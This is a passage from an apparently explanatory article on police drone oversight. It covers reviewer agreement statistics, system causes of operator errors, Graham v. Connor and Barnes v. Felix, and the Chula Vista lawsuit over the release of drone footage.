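If the two reviewers agree on 92% of incidents, kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about 0.16, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Each reviewer rejects five incidents in 100, but they reject only one in common, so whether an officer faces discipline depends mostly on which reviewer gets the file.

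Two reviewers who approve everything will always agree, so agreement between reviewers doesn't prove that a review was good. Departments need to give reviewers some cases with a known answer, as they would for operators.

### Individual fault and system causes

After police use force, reviewers usually ask whether someone broke a rule. That question is necessary, but stopping there can leave the cause of an error in place. Suppose a drone's tracker switches from the man it was following to a bystander, and officers tackle the bystander. Reviewers looking for individual fault may conclude that the operator failed to monitor the video, and send the operator for retraining. To find system causes, they would need to ask why nothing marked the moment when the two men crossed paths, how many drones the operator was supervising, and whether a radio correction could have reached the officers in time.

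Aviation separates these two jobs. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes to prevent the next one, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in suits for damages. Witnesses have less reason to hide their mistakes from investigators who aren't deciding who pays. Police can address most of the concern that a review of the system could be used to excuse a reckless officer by also keeping the disciplinary review and giving it to a different team.

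A department can test whether an error was one person's fault by showing the same minute of drone video, with the same software marks, to ten other operators who don't know how the incident ended. If eight of them also miss the switch, retraining the operator who was on shift won't help much. Ten people give only a rough estimate, as the true share who would miss it could be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

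### What courts consider

American courts judge police force under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable seizures. The main test comes from *Graham v. Connor*, decided by the Supreme Court in 1989. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, had hurried into a shop for orange juice to stop an insulin reaction, seen a long queue and hurried out again. A police officer who was watching found this suspicious and stopped the car he left in. Officers handcuffed Graham and injured him before they learned that nothing had happened at the shop. (A drone operator could easily make the same mistake, since a sick man rushing out of a shop looks much like a robber from above.)

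The Court held that judges must ask whether the force was objectively reasonable from the perspective of an officer on the scene, without the benefit of hindsight. It told them to allow for the fact that officers often have to make split-second decisions.

Some courts took this to mean that only the last seconds counted. In *Barnes v. Felix*, Texas officer Roberto Felix stopped Ashtian Barnes in 2016 over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive away, Felix jumped onto the car's door sill and, two seconds later, fired into the car without being able to see inside, killing Barnes. The lower courts considered only those two seconds, when Felix was clinging to a moving car, and found the shooting lawful.

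The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach in *Barnes v. Felix* in May 2025. It said that the inquiry into force "has no time limit" and that earlier events may show why an officer would reasonably see ambiguous conduct as threatening, or as innocent. But it also restated that the relevant facts are those "then known to the officer". The Court didn't decide whether creating the danger should count against an officer.

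In September 2025, the Fifth Circuit considered the whole stop in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) and again ruled for Felix, concluding that he had acted reasonably throughout. Barnes's family had argued that Felix's explanations varied "wildly", and that only his testimony supported some details that the dash camera couldn't confirm. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, objected that the ruling kept the question of reasonableness from a jury. In a *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), the family asked the Supreme Court to review the case again.

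Neither case involved a drone. If courts apply the rule to drone information as they do to other information, its effect will depend on what reached the officer, so what the operator reports matters.

| What happened before the shooting | Probable effect on the officer's case |
|---|---|
| The operator wrongly reported a gun and the officer heard it | The officer's fear looks more reasonable |
| The operator reported a lighter and the officer heard it | The officer's fear looks less reasonable |
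| The operator saw a lighter but didn't say so | Little, because the officer didn't know |
| The video was available on the officer's phone | Depends on whether the officer watched it |

The top row is the most troubling. An operator's false report can make the shooting of an unarmed man lawful, because the officer reasonably believed it. The operator made the error but didn't use force, and suing the city is difficult if no officer broke the law. A court can therefore consider the whole incident and apply the test correctly without addressing the error that caused the death. A department that stopped its own review once a court had cleared the officer would miss the one mistake it could prevent from happening again.

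Before *Barnes*, a court that looked only at the last two seconds before an officer used force might have ignored a radio report made two minutes earlier. Both sides now have reason to ask for that report, the drone video, and the log of who was watching. Departments that don't keep these records may find it harder to defend an officer who relied on a drone.

### The fight over Chula Vista's footage

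Lawyers in a lawsuit over use of force can demand drone video, but residents and journalists usually have to rely on public records law. In April 2021, Arturo Castañares, the publisher of La Prensa San Diego, used that law to request all police drone footage from the previous month from Chula Vista. He offered to exclude anything that was part of an open investigation.

The city gave Castañares other records but refused the video, arguing that all of it was exempt as records of investigations. It also pointed out that it already published flight paths and call summaries, answered residents' questions about particular flights, and had offered him a tour. It said blurring faces and homes would take too much work. DroneXL (2025) reports the city's estimate that one employee would need 230 days to process the month's video, or about 20 working hours for every hour of footage.

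Castañares sued, and in April 2023 the trial judge ruled for the city. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in December, holding that drone footage isn't automatically exempt. EFF had supported Castañares, arguing that a blanket exemption would make it harder for the public to oversee the programme. The ruling requires the city to sort its videos into three groups:

- Videos in an investigation file are exempt.
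- Videos from an inquiry into whether someone broke the law are exempt even if police never opened a file.
- Videos of other factual inquiries, such as a check for debris on a road, may have to be released unless another exemption applies.

The California Supreme Court declined to review the decision on 10 April 2024, according to Best Best & Krieger's *California Supreme Court Denies Petition for Review in Police Drone Footage Case*. The case went back to the trial judge, who asked for a list. Of 356 videos, the city put 298 in the first group, 51 in the second and 7 in the third, then argued that even those seven should stay secret. Castañares disputed 37 of the classifications and exemptions. The judge watched the disputed videos, ordered the release of 25, some with faces and addresses blurred, and called one of the city's arguments "borderline frivolous", according to La Prensa San Diego's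 *LPSD Publisher Wins Lawsuit Over Police Drone Videos* (2025).

The city council voted to appeal once more, and the City of Chula Vista said the ruling created tension with laws that protect private information. The state's Supreme Court turned the city down for a second time in August 2025, StateScoop reported, and that ended the case. In October a judge ordered the city to pay $499,114 for Castañares's lawyers, according to La Prensa San Diego's *CV Ordered to Pay $500K to LPSD Lawyers in Drone Case*. That is about $20,000 for each video, not counting the city's own legal costs, which had reached about $400,000 by December 2023.

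The precedent matters more than the 25 videos because it applies across California and stops police from withholding all drone videos without reviewing each one. The videos are mostly uneventful. In one, a drone looks for a burning car, finds nothing and flies home. Footage like this could help an outsider check whether operators were right to report that nothing was there.

It is much less useful for checking decisions made in seconds. A false weapon report or a wrong track is most likely on a call that ends in an arrest or a shooting, and video from those calls will usually be among the 84% that the city placed in investigation files, a classification Castañares never challenged. For those incidents, the public depends on a court case, a voluntary release or an inspector who is better able to get records than New York's was.
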